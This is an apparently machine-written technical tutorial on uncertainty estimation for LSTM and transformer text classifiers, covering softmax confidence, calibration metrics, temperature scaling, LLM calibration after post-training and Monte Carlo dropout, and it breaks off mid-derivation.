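# Uncertainty estimation for transformer and LSTM text models: Monte Carlo dropout, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and softmax-based confidence

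## What an uncertainty estimate for a text model is

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of twenty topics for a news article. An uncertainty estimate is a number given with the label that should be high when the label is likely to be wrong. A hospital that sorts written complaints by urgency could use this number to pass doubtful cases to a nurse. In *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, Ulmer (2024) gives this kind of triage as an example and notes that a confident error may leave an urgent case untreated.

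Three methods estimate uncertainty from one neural network or one training run. Softmax-based confidence needs the least computation and takes the estimate directly from the network's output layer, called the softmax layer. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) repeats the prediction while randomly switching off parts of the network. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise during training and collects many versions of the network.

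### From a sentence to a label

A neural network might have to classify the review "The food was good but we waited an hour" as positive, neutral or negative. Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. If each word is one token, the network has to turn nine vectors into one label.

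A recurrent network processes the vectors in order. At each step it computes a new hidden state, itself a vector, from the previous state and the current token. Plain recurrent networks learn poorly from words far back in the text, because the error signal that drives training decays as it passes back through the steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, added an internal memory with multiplicative gates that learn to open and close access to it. This design, the LSTM, could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. After the word "hour", the hidden state depends on the whole review. Lecture slides from Stanford (2022) describe using that final state as the summary as the basic way to classify a sentence.

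*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) replaced the word-by-word procedure with the transformer, in which each layer computes, for every position in the text, a weighted average over all positions. The layer forms a query, a key and a value from each vector. The new vector for "good" includes the value for "hour", weighted by the scaled and normalised dot product of the query for "good" with the key for "hour". A single layer can therefore combine information from the two words directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry information about "good" through the four words between them. A weighted average ignores word order, so the transformer adds a code for its position to each token's vector. The original model translated between languages. Later classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which start from weights already trained on large amounts of raw text, keep the attention layers and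 commonly use the final vector of a special marker token as the summary of the text.

Both designs thus end with one vector. A last layer converts it into one number per label, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the logits are 2 for neutral, 1 for negative and 0 for positive, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "neutral". Its softmax confidence is 0.67, the largest class probability in one ordinary forward pass (one run of an input through the network). One minus this figure, 0.33, is an uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the baseline for judging other scores. The formula does not guarantee that labels given with confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time.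 Softmax turns any three logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, even when the input is in a language absent from the training data.

The network also contains dropout, which was originally used only during training. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, designed it to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit chance features of its training examples. For each training example, dropout makes a new random selection of units, keeping each with a fixed probability p and setting the rest to zero. The example passes through the resulting thinned network, and the weight update uses only that network. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, all sharing the same weights, and training uses almost none of them.

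At test time Srivastava and colleagues keep every unit and multiply its outgoing weights by p, the probability of keeping the unit during training. If a unit's output is 4 and p is 0.5, training passes on 4 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2, and the scaled weights give the same result as passing on 2 every time. (Most papers quote the probability of dropping a unit instead. The base transformer of Vaswani and colleagues has a dropout rate of 0.1, so p is 0.9.) A finished classifier is therefore deterministic. The review about the hour's wait gets the logits 2, 1 and 0 on every forward pass, so repeating the pass adds no information unless one turns dropout back on.

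### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, arises when the text itself doesn't determine the label. Xiao and Wang (2018), in *Quantifying Uncertainties in Natural Language Processing Tasks*, give the example of a Yelp review consisting only of the word "good", whose writer may have given three, four or five stars. With a million more reviews, we could estimate very precisely how often such reviews come with each rating, but we still wouldn't know which rating this writer gave.

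A model can also be uncertain about a restaurant review because it is written in a dialect absent from the training data. Speakers of the dialect may see at once that the review is praise, but training never adjusted the network's weights to its words. This uncertainty about the weights is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and enough labelled reviews in the dialect would remove much of it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example, a model trained mainly on English and then applied to a language with little training text. Distinguishing model uncertainty from ambiguity in the label helps in deciding whether to pay for more labelled data, which would help with the dialect but not with "good".

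The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone with perfect knowledge of the true distribution of labels given the input. It adds that changing the problem, for instance by measuring further features, can still reduce this uncertainty. If the classifier had the reviewer's past ratings along with the word "good", the three candidates might shrink to one. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the two kinds are distinct only within a chosen model. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but full knowledge of the coin's physical state would make it partly predictable.

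Real reviews support this. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, a 2026 paper, classifies the restaurant review "Food was superb but the service was atrocious" as high in epistemic and low in aleatoric uncertainty. The paper's explanation is that the model has no settled way to combine conflicting aspects. Many readers would call the review ambiguous and reverse the two labels. Its aleatoric score, 0.47, was well above the 0.08 to 0.25 of three clear-cut reviews in the same table.

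Some evidence suggests that an estimate of data uncertainty can track real ambiguity. Xiao and Wang trained an LSTM to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text, and had it output a variance as well as a mean for each logit. The model estimated higher data uncertainty for words with more mixed tags in the training data, such as "Hong", which begins names of several types, than for words such as "defended", which is never part of a name. They concede that the variance of a logit is only a surrogate for uncertainty about the label.

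### The predictive distribution

Bayesian statistics gives model uncertainty an exact form. Let θ stand for all the weights of the network and D for the training data. A prior p(θ) expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood p(D | θ), the probability of the training data under those weights, into the posterior p(θ | D), the probability distribution over weights given both the prior and the data:

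p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

For a new text x and a label y, the predictive distribution is then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The integral averages the class probabilities predicted under all weight settings, counting each setting in proportion to its posterior probability. Srivastava and colleagues describe this average as the best way to regularise a network of fixed size, given unlimited computation.

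Ordinary training finds one parameter setting, θ̂. Predicting with only that setting is equivalent to replacing the posterior in the formula with a point mass at θ̂, which reduces the integral to p(y | x, θ̂), the softmax output. This output can still reflect data uncertainty, for example by spreading the probabilities for "good" over three ratings, but it leaves out model uncertainty.

Suppose two weight settings fit the training data equally well, and for the dialect review one gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.15. Their average is 0.55. A single training run that happened to end at the more favourable setting would output 0.95, with no trace of the disagreement. For some other review both settings might give 0.55, and the average would again be 0.55, so one has to look at the spread of the individual predictions to tell the cases apart. Where the output is a number,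 such as a star rating, the law of total variance makes the split exact:

Var(y | x, D) = Var_θ(E[y | x, θ]) + E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)]

Xiao and Wang define model uncertainty as the variance of the means and data uncertainty as the mean of the variances. If two equally probable settings predict 2 and 4 stars on average, each with a variance of 0.5, model uncertainty is 1, data uncertainty is 0.5 and the total is 1.5.

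Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size. The layers are non-linear, which rules out a formula, and the weights are too numerous for numerical integration. The usual substitute is to draw M weight settings and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x, θ_m)

The error of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many predictions. Ulmer adds that the average approaches the right value only if the samples come from the true posterior, not an approximation to it. MC dropout gets its samples by leaving dropout on at test time, so that each random mask gives a different θ_m. SGLD gets them by adding Gaussian noise to gradient descent steps and saving the weights at intervals.

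Both count as single-model methods because they need one network or one training run, in contrast to a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The term says little about cost at test time, since MC dropout and SGLD still average many predictions. With M predictions per text the bill looks like this:

| Method | Training runs | Weight settings stored | Forward passes per text |
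|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 1 | M |
| SGLD | 1 | M | M |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M |

Xiao and Wang used ten dropout samples for sentiment analysis and fifty for a language model.

### Measuring the quality of an estimate

An uncertainty score is calibrated if its values match how often the model is wrong. A score that isn't calibrated can still be good if it gives wrong answers higher values than right ones.

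The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model makes ten predictions at 0.9 confidence and seven are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. If the other ten predictions in the test set have 0.6 confidence and six are correct, that bin has no gap and the ECE is 0.1. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) used fifteen bins and found that RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.024 when classifying questions by type, with 97.4% accuracy, and 0.095 on newsgroup posts, with 86.0% accuracy.

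A low ECE does not prove that a score is useful. If two labels are equally frequent, a classifier that ignores the text and always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero, because half its answers are right. Ulmer points out more generally that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that the distribution that minimises it need not be the true one, and that the choice of bins can distort the result.

To measure ranking, treat the detection of wrong answers as a task of its own. Suppose five answers have these uncertainty scores:

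| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Suppose every answer whose score exceeds some threshold is flagged. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it, the ROC AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Here there are six such pairs. The wrong answer at 0.6 has a higher score than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.3 has a higher score than two of them, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless score has a ROC AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has a ROC AUC of 1.

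The risk-coverage curve describes a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate on those. If the system answers the five inputs in order of rising uncertainty, the risk is 0 after one answer, 0 after two, 1/3 after three, 1/4 after four and 2/5 after all five. The mean of these risks, about 0.20, approximates the area under the curve, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking would only reduce it to 0.13, because two of the five answers are wrong. Unlike ROC AUC, the area therefore reflects both the quality of the uncertainty score and the accuracy of the classifier. Vazhentsev and colleagues plot a cumulative sum of losses and report areas well above 1, which are not comparable with the 0.20 here.

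Confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, eight right at 0.99 confidence and two wrong at 0.97. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the ROC AUC is 1, but average confidence is 0.986 against an accuracy of 0.8, and with all ten answers in one bin the ECE is about 0.19. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* reports a similar mismatch in an underconfident LSTM for English text, which had an accuracy of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.78, while its uncertainty scores reached an ROC AUC of 0.88 on a detection task. The LSTM's probabilities were evidently far too flat, since its prediction sets, which add labels until their probabilities sum to a chosen level, held 144 labels on average. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, can often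 correct such miscalibration.

In the reverse case, the classifier gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.8 and gets eight right. The ECE is zero, but the ROC AUC is 0.5, so using confidence to decide which answers to withhold would catch the two errors no more reliably than choosing at random. Recalibration cannot help, because equal scores stay equal under any rescaling.

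## Confidence from the softmax layer and its calibration

### Three scores from one forward pass

One forward pass already supplies everything needed for the cheapest uncertainty scores. Suppose a classifier gives the review "Lovely evening, though the soup was cold" the logits 4 for positive, 1 for neutral and 0 for negative. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Writing p₁ for the largest probability and p₂ for the second largest, we get:

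Maximum probability: p₁ = 0.94

Margin: p₁ − p₂ = 0.89

Entropy: −Σ_k p_k ln p_k = 0.27

A high maximum probability, a high margin or low entropy indicates confidence. With three labels, entropy ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to ln 3 (about 1.10), when all three are equally likely.

Maximum probability, entropy and margin always rank texts in the same order when there are two labels, because each depends only on the larger probability, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, suppose one text has probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The prediction for the first text is more certain by maximum probability and by entropy (0.74 against 1.07), but much less certain by margin (0.01 against 0.175), because its top two probabilities are nearly equal. Most calibration studies use the maximum probability, also called the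 softmax confidence.

### Why training raises confidence too far

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for a text with correct label y is −ln p_y. If "positive" is correct, the loss on the soup review is −ln 0.936, or 0.066. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

where the target t_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. For the review this gives −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. Gradient descent therefore raises the positive logit and lowers the other two, although the classifier already has the label right. All three derivatives reach zero only when p_y is exactly 1, and no finite logits produce that.

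Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer would change the logits to 8, 2 and 0, the confidence to 0.997 and the loss to 0.003. Once the network labels every training text correctly, scaling up in this way lowers the loss on all of them, however large the weights already are. But it can raise the loss on a new text. If the correct label for the soup review is "neutral", doubling the logits raises the loss from 3.07 to 6.00. The predicted label stays the same, so the error rate doesn't change.

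Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in an image classifier with 110 layers. Late in training, its cross-entropy on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy). Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the ECE, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

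With unlimited data, the true label probabilities minimise cross-entropy, so the loss itself does not cause miscalibration. The problem arises when the network can completely fit a finite training set, though this may not be the whole explanation. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point to theoretical results on logistic regression with very many features, where calibration does not simply get worse as parameters are added.

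### Inputs unlike the training data

Later corrections can reduce this kind of overconfidence, but none can supply the model uncertainty that a single softmax output leaves out.

The last layer computes logits as a linear function of the vector that summarises the text. Confidence therefore depends on how far this vector lies from the decision boundary, where two labels tie, and not on how far it lies from the training data. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and the difference between their logits equals a single feature h. If h ranges from −3 to 3 in the training texts, confidence on those texts is at most about 0.95. A text with h = 10 is far outside that range but gets a confidence of 0.99995.

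Suppose a second feature is zero in every training review but large in reviews written in an unfamiliar dialect. Training without weight decay never changes this feature's weight, which keeps its random starting value, say 0.5 in one training run and −0.5 in another. The two networks agree on every training review. For a dialect review with a first feature of 1 (with weight 1) and a second feature of 10, the logit difference is 1 + 5 = 6 in one network and 1 − 5 = −4 in the other, so the probability of "positive" is 0.998 or 0.018. Each network alone is close to certain, but their average is 0.51, which fairly reflects how little information the training data contain about the dialect.

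In real text, the misleading feature may be a single word. Kim and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Moon and others that pre-trained encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa tend to rely on keywords more than on the relations between words, and can remain overconfident on texts from outside the training distribution that contain those keywords. For example, a restaurant review classifier might confidently label a message about "delicious gossip" as a favourable review.

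Softmax confidence can still be useful on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) note in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that it is a common baseline for detecting them. However, it can fail badly without warning.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive constant T before the softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

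The soup review, with logits 4, 1 and 0, then gets these probabilities:

| T | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.04 |

The predicted label is "positive" at every temperature, so accuracy cannot change. As T grows, all three probabilities approach 1/3, and as T shrinks towards 0, the top probability approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that always preserves the predicted label, apart from transformations that have the same effect on the probabilities. More flexible linear corrections can change labels, and they also overfit. One of Guo and colleagues' classifiers had an ECE of 0.165 on an image task with 100 classes. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the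 logits by a fitted matrix, raised the ECE to 0.255, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.013.

One chooses T by minimising the cross-entropy on labelled texts held out from training. For example, a classifier with two labels might have a logit difference of 4 on every held-out text, which gives a confidence of 0.982, but be right on only 80% of the texts. The loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.8, which requires 4/T = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so T is 2.9. When the logits vary between texts, the best temperature still makes the mean loss on the held-out labels equal to the mean entropy of the rescaled predictions. The search for T takes a fraction of a second.

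The fit can go wrong when the held-out set is small. If the classifier makes no errors on that set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the classifier ends up with a confidence of 1 for every input. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

Does temperature scaling help to tell right answers from wrong ones? With two labels it can't. Softmax confidence is then

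1 / (1 + exp(−|z₁ − z₂| / T))

which rises with the gap between the logits whatever the temperature. A text with a larger gap has the higher confidence at T = 1, at T = 2 and at every other value, so the ranking of texts never changes, and neither does the ROC AUC.

With three labels the ranking can change. Set the soup review beside a second text with logits 10, 7.5 and 0:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
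|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 0.736 |
| 10, 7.5, 0 | 0.924 | 0.773 |

The soup review is the more confident prediction at T = 1 and the less confident one at T = 2. Two other labels compete with its top label, and both gain probability as the temperature rises. The other text has only one serious competing label, and the third stays negligible. Temperature scaling can change the ranking because it uses all the logits. A correction based only on the confidence score could not do so consistently, since it would have to treat all texts with the same score alike. The change in ranking may improve or worsen error detection, because fitting the temperature minimizes the loss without regard to the ranking.

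A temperature of 2 would reduce the more confident network's confidence on the dialect review from 0.998 to 0.95. That is still far too high, and held-out reviews in the ordinary dialect give no reason to choose a higher temperature.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing addresses overconfidence during training by replacing the target of 1 for the correct label with 1 − α and spreading the remaining α equally over the other K − 1 labels. With three labels and α = 0.1, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

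The derivative of the loss is still p_k − t_k, but it now reaches zero at finite logits, when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/0.05), about 2.9. In the soup review, the positive label has a probability of 0.936, above its target of 0.9, so a training step now lowers its logit, whereas a step with ordinary targets would raise it.

Label smoothing softens the label of a plainly enthusiastic review as much as that of an ambiguous one. If a classifier gets the plainly enthusiastic reviews right 99 times in 100 but has learned to give them a confidence of 0.9, it is underconfident on them.

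### From LSTMs to BERT and RoBERTa

Guo and colleagues (2017) tested two text models that predate the transformer. One averages the word vectors of a document and passes the result through three layers. The other, TreeLSTM, is an LSTM that combines the words of a sentence along its grammatical tree instead of from left to right. On news posts in twenty categories, temperature scaling cut the averaging model's ECE from 0.080 to 0.041. On film reviews, it cut TreeLSTM's ECE from 0.066 to 0.018 with two labels and from 0.067 to 0.026 with five. On Reuters news, where the averaging model had an error rate of only 3%, its ECE was already below 0.01 and scaling did not improve it.

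Temperature scaling clearly outperformed the other methods on the image tasks in the same study, but not on the text tasks. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the confidences, had a calibration error of 0.017 on both versions of the film-review task.

Three years later Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, asked whether BERT and RoBERTa had the same problem. They had reason to expect it, since each has 110 million parameters, against 4 million for ESIM, an LSTM model, and 382,000 for a simpler model called DA. They trained all four on three tasks and tested each on data of the same kind (in-domain) and on a related but different dataset (out-of-domain):

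- Inference: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? Training used the SNLI corpus, and the out-of-domain test was MNLI, which covers several other genres.
- Paraphrase: do two sentences mean the same? The models trained on questions from the website Quora and faced pairs of tweets out of domain.
- Common sense: which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible? Training used SWAG, and the out-of-domain test was HellaSWAG, a harder set built to defeat pre-trained models.

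Their ECE without any correction, in-domain and then out-of-domain, was:

| Model | Inference | Paraphrase | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.010 / 0.088 | 0.034 / 0.098 | 0.060 / 0.404 |
| ESIM | 0.013 / 0.128 | 0.037 / 0.084 | 0.070 / 0.196 |
| BERT | 0.025 / 0.070 | 0.027 / 0.085 | 0.025 / 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 0.019 / 0.036 | 0.023 / 0.096 | 0.018 / 0.119 |

The pre-trained models' out-of-domain calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of earlier models. This much-cited figure comes from the most favourable comparison, between RoBERTa (0.036) and ESIM (0.128) on MNLI. On the tweets, RoBERTa's calibration error was slightly higher than ESIM's. In-domain, the small models were better calibrated on SNLI, though less accurate. Still, the pre-trained models had a low ECE on all three in-domain tests, and they were less overconfident than would be expected for their size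 from the pattern in Guo and colleagues' image classifiers.

Pre-training itself probably contributes to good calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it improved the calibration of image classifiers even where accuracy hardly changed. In their experiments on mislabelled images, pre-trained networks needed 10 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for networks trained from scratch. Shorter training gives the loss less time to inflate confidence on labels the network has already fitted, although none of these studies isolated that effect for text.

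Desai and Durrett then fitted temperatures on in-domain data. RoBERTa's in-domain ECE fell to between 0.008 and 0.009 on every task. Out of domain, its ECE fell from 0.036 to 0.015 on MNLI, but only from 0.096 to 0.079 on the tweets and from 0.119 to 0.112 on HellaSWAG. For BERT on HellaSWAG, the best temperature was 3.61, but the in-domain SWAG data gave 0.99, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Temperature scaling can only correct for the amount of overconfidence in the held-out data used to fit it.

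Label smoothing with α = 0.1 had nearly the opposite effect. It raised RoBERTa's in-domain ECE on every task, for example from 0.018 to 0.088 on SWAG, and lowered it on HellaSWAG from 0.119 to 0.021. RoBERTa answered only 42% of HellaSWAG questions correctly, so a method that lowers confidence on all inputs was bound to improve calibration there. On MNLI, where RoBERTa was still 79% accurate, smoothing raised ECE slightly, from 0.036 to 0.045. I read these results more as evidence that lower confidence suits a test on which the model does badly than as evidence that smoothing detects unfamiliar text.

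Later work on fine-tuned encoders was less reassuring. Kim and colleagues found RoBERTa overconfident on three classification tasks with between 5,000 and 9,000 training texts each, far fewer than in a large corpus such as SNLI. Training on a tenth of those texts raised ECE from 0.041 to 0.074 on film reviews and from 0.095 to 0.114 on newsgroup posts. On the full data, label smoothing changed ECE little, to 0.038 on the reviews and 0.098 on the posts.

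Replacing cross-entropy with the Brier loss, the squared difference between the probabilities and the 0-or-1 targets, worked better, with an ECE of 0.030 on the reviews and 0.071 on the posts. Its gradient with respect to the logits shrinks much faster as the probability of the correct class nears 1, so an example the model already fits adds little further confidence. Accuracy stayed about the same on the full data, but with a tenth of the reviews it dropped from 91.2% to 89.5%. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2021 comparison by Dan and Roth in which smaller pre-trained transformers gave more reliable predictions than larger ones, so model size may matter after all.

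### Large language models on multiple-choice questions

A large language model is also a softmax classifier, with every token in its vocabulary as a possible label. To measure its confidence on a multiple-choice question, researchers put the question and its options into the prompt, end it with a cue such as "Answer:", and read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. They usually rescale these four probabilities to sum to 1.

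The rescaling matters most for base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that, under its main prompt, base models put an average of 24% of their probability on the four letters, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. Without rescaling, a base model's low probabilities for the letters would look like uncertainty about chemistry, when they mainly reflect uncertainty about whether a letter should come next.

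Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It typically combines instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers, with training on human preferences between answers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had already documented in 2023 that this harmed calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect in six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of questions from 57 disciplines. They tested each base model, its post-trained version with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained version with its chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The ECE values were:

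| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Averaged over the six, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with the plain prompt and to 0.22 with the template, while accuracy rose by almost 5 percentage points. Within each family, the larger post-trained model was better calibrated.

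The paper describes an ECE computed over all four options, but its figures fit only the usual calculation, which uses just the chosen answer. Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of questions correctly. If it had put all its probability on one option every time, its ECE would be 0.42 on the chosen answer alone, which matches the reported value, but only about 0.21 over all four options. The model therefore gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, although more than 40% of its answers were wrong.

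The pattern holds beyond these six. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared 15 base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU and three other question sets, and found that tuning significantly worsened calibration. They added up the probabilities of variants such as "A", "A." and "a", so the result does not depend on how a model writes the letter. Müller and colleagues looked at the distribution of confidence scores as well as their average error. They found that on four question sets many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put almost all the probability on one letter, whatever the question.

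Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering behaved differently from one another. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the probability collapsed onto one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models considered several options in their reasoning, and their calibration stayed close to that of base models or improved on it. Müller and colleagues suspect differences in training but could not inspect how the models were trained. The Magistral result needs some caution because the model often failed to stop reasoning, and the researchers had to cut its text short and add a sentence announcing the answer. The measurement itself is also problematic, because after a page of reasoning that ends in favour of C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

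Why should base models be well calibrated in the first place? *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation

 in a study of open-ended questions, based on a link between calibration and low loss. If a simple correction such as a new temperature could make a model's probabilities fit the text better, it would also lower the cross-entropy, and pre-training minimises exactly that. A model with no such easy improvement left must be roughly calibrated. The argument does not carry over to a classifier that has fitted all its training labels, where low training loss says little about new texts.

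Post-training has different objectives. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard preference training keeps widening the gap between the logits of preferred and rejected answers, much as cross-entropy training does for labels the model already fits. Benchmark scoring may add to the effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

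The chat template's share of the damage is less clear. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results, the changed weights account for about five sixths of the rise in ECE. Huang and colleagues also blame mainly the weights, but their counts on open-ended questions suggest that the template mattered more for one model. The base version of Llama 3 8B made 18 errors at a confidence of 0.95 or more, while the post-trained version made 637 with the template and 108 without it.

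A single temperature can undo much of the miscalibration, and it can be fitted without labelled answers. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. On questions where the two models' top options differ, matching the probabilities pushes the temperature too high. An earlier method dropped these questions, but SupportCal keeps them at reduced weight. To set the weight, it divides the base model's probability for the post-trained model's top option by its probability for its own top option, then multiplies the result by the average of the same ratio in other pre-trained models. If the base model's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, for example, its ratio is 0.75.

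On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the uncorrected ECE was 0.206 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.504 for Gemma 3 4B. SupportCal reduced these to 0.034 and 0.029. Its average ECE over twelve models was 0.051, compared with 0.067 for the method that drops disagreements.

A confidence score can be useless even when the ECE is low, as with the classifier that gave every answer a confidence of 0.8. Müller and colleagues warn that this can happen when a model's confidences fall in a narrow range near its average accuracy.

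## Monte Carlo dropout: the method and its version for recurrent networks

A single softmax output cannot show whether a second, equally well-trained network would have given the opposite label. Monte Carlo dropout tests for such disagreement within one network by comparing its predictions when different units are randomly dropped.

### The procedure

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way, keeping each unit with probability p.
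2. At test time, leave dropout on and omit the usual scaling of the weights by p.
3. For a text x, draw M random masks and run one forward pass with each. This gives M vectors of class probabilities.
4. Average the M vectors, output the label with the highest average probability, and compute an uncertainty score from the vectors.

(Most papers write T for the number of passes, but T already stands for temperature here.)

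Recall the dialect review, whose two features had the values 1 and 10. A network with weights of 1 and 0.5 gave it a logit difference of 6 and a confidence of 0.998. Suppose training had used dropout on both features with p = 0.5. Before scaling, the weights are then 2 and 1, and there are four equally likely masks:

| Features kept | Logit difference | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 1.000 |
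| Second only | 10 | 1.000 |
| First only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

The average is 0.85, which is less confident than 0.998. It is still far above the 0.51 from averaging two separately trained networks, because a mask can delete the second feature but cannot reverse the sign of its weight.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) note in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that earlier work had already presented the averaging of dropout predictions as model averaging. They added an argument that the masks are samples from an approximate posterior, to justify using the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The method's practical appeal is that training does not change, which *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts as its advantage over other Bayesian networks and over ensembles. The passes can also run in parallel, so prediction need not take longer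 than a single ordinary pass.

Some large language models are released with a dropout rate of zero, which makes all M passes identical. To get varying predictions from them, *Distilling What Matters* (2026) switches all dropout layers to training mode, sets the dropout rate in the attention layers to 0.1, and restores the original settings afterwards. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes adding dropout layers to a finished network and choosing the rate that gives the lowest loss on validation data. The weights of such a network were not trained with dropout masks, and Gal and Ghahramani's argument depends on that training.

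### Dropout training as variational inference

Since the exact posterior p(θ | D) is out of reach, variational inference takes a family of simpler distributions q(θ) and searches for the member closest to it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln q(θ) − ln p(θ | D) over weights drawn from q. By Bayes' rule, this differs only by a constant from

−∫ q(θ) ln p(D | θ) dθ + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

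so minimising one minimises the other, and the second expression needs only the likelihood and the prior. Its first term is low when weights drawn from q fit the training labels. The second term grows as q moves away from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a family that makes this expression match dropout. Let w_k be the weights leaving unit k. Then

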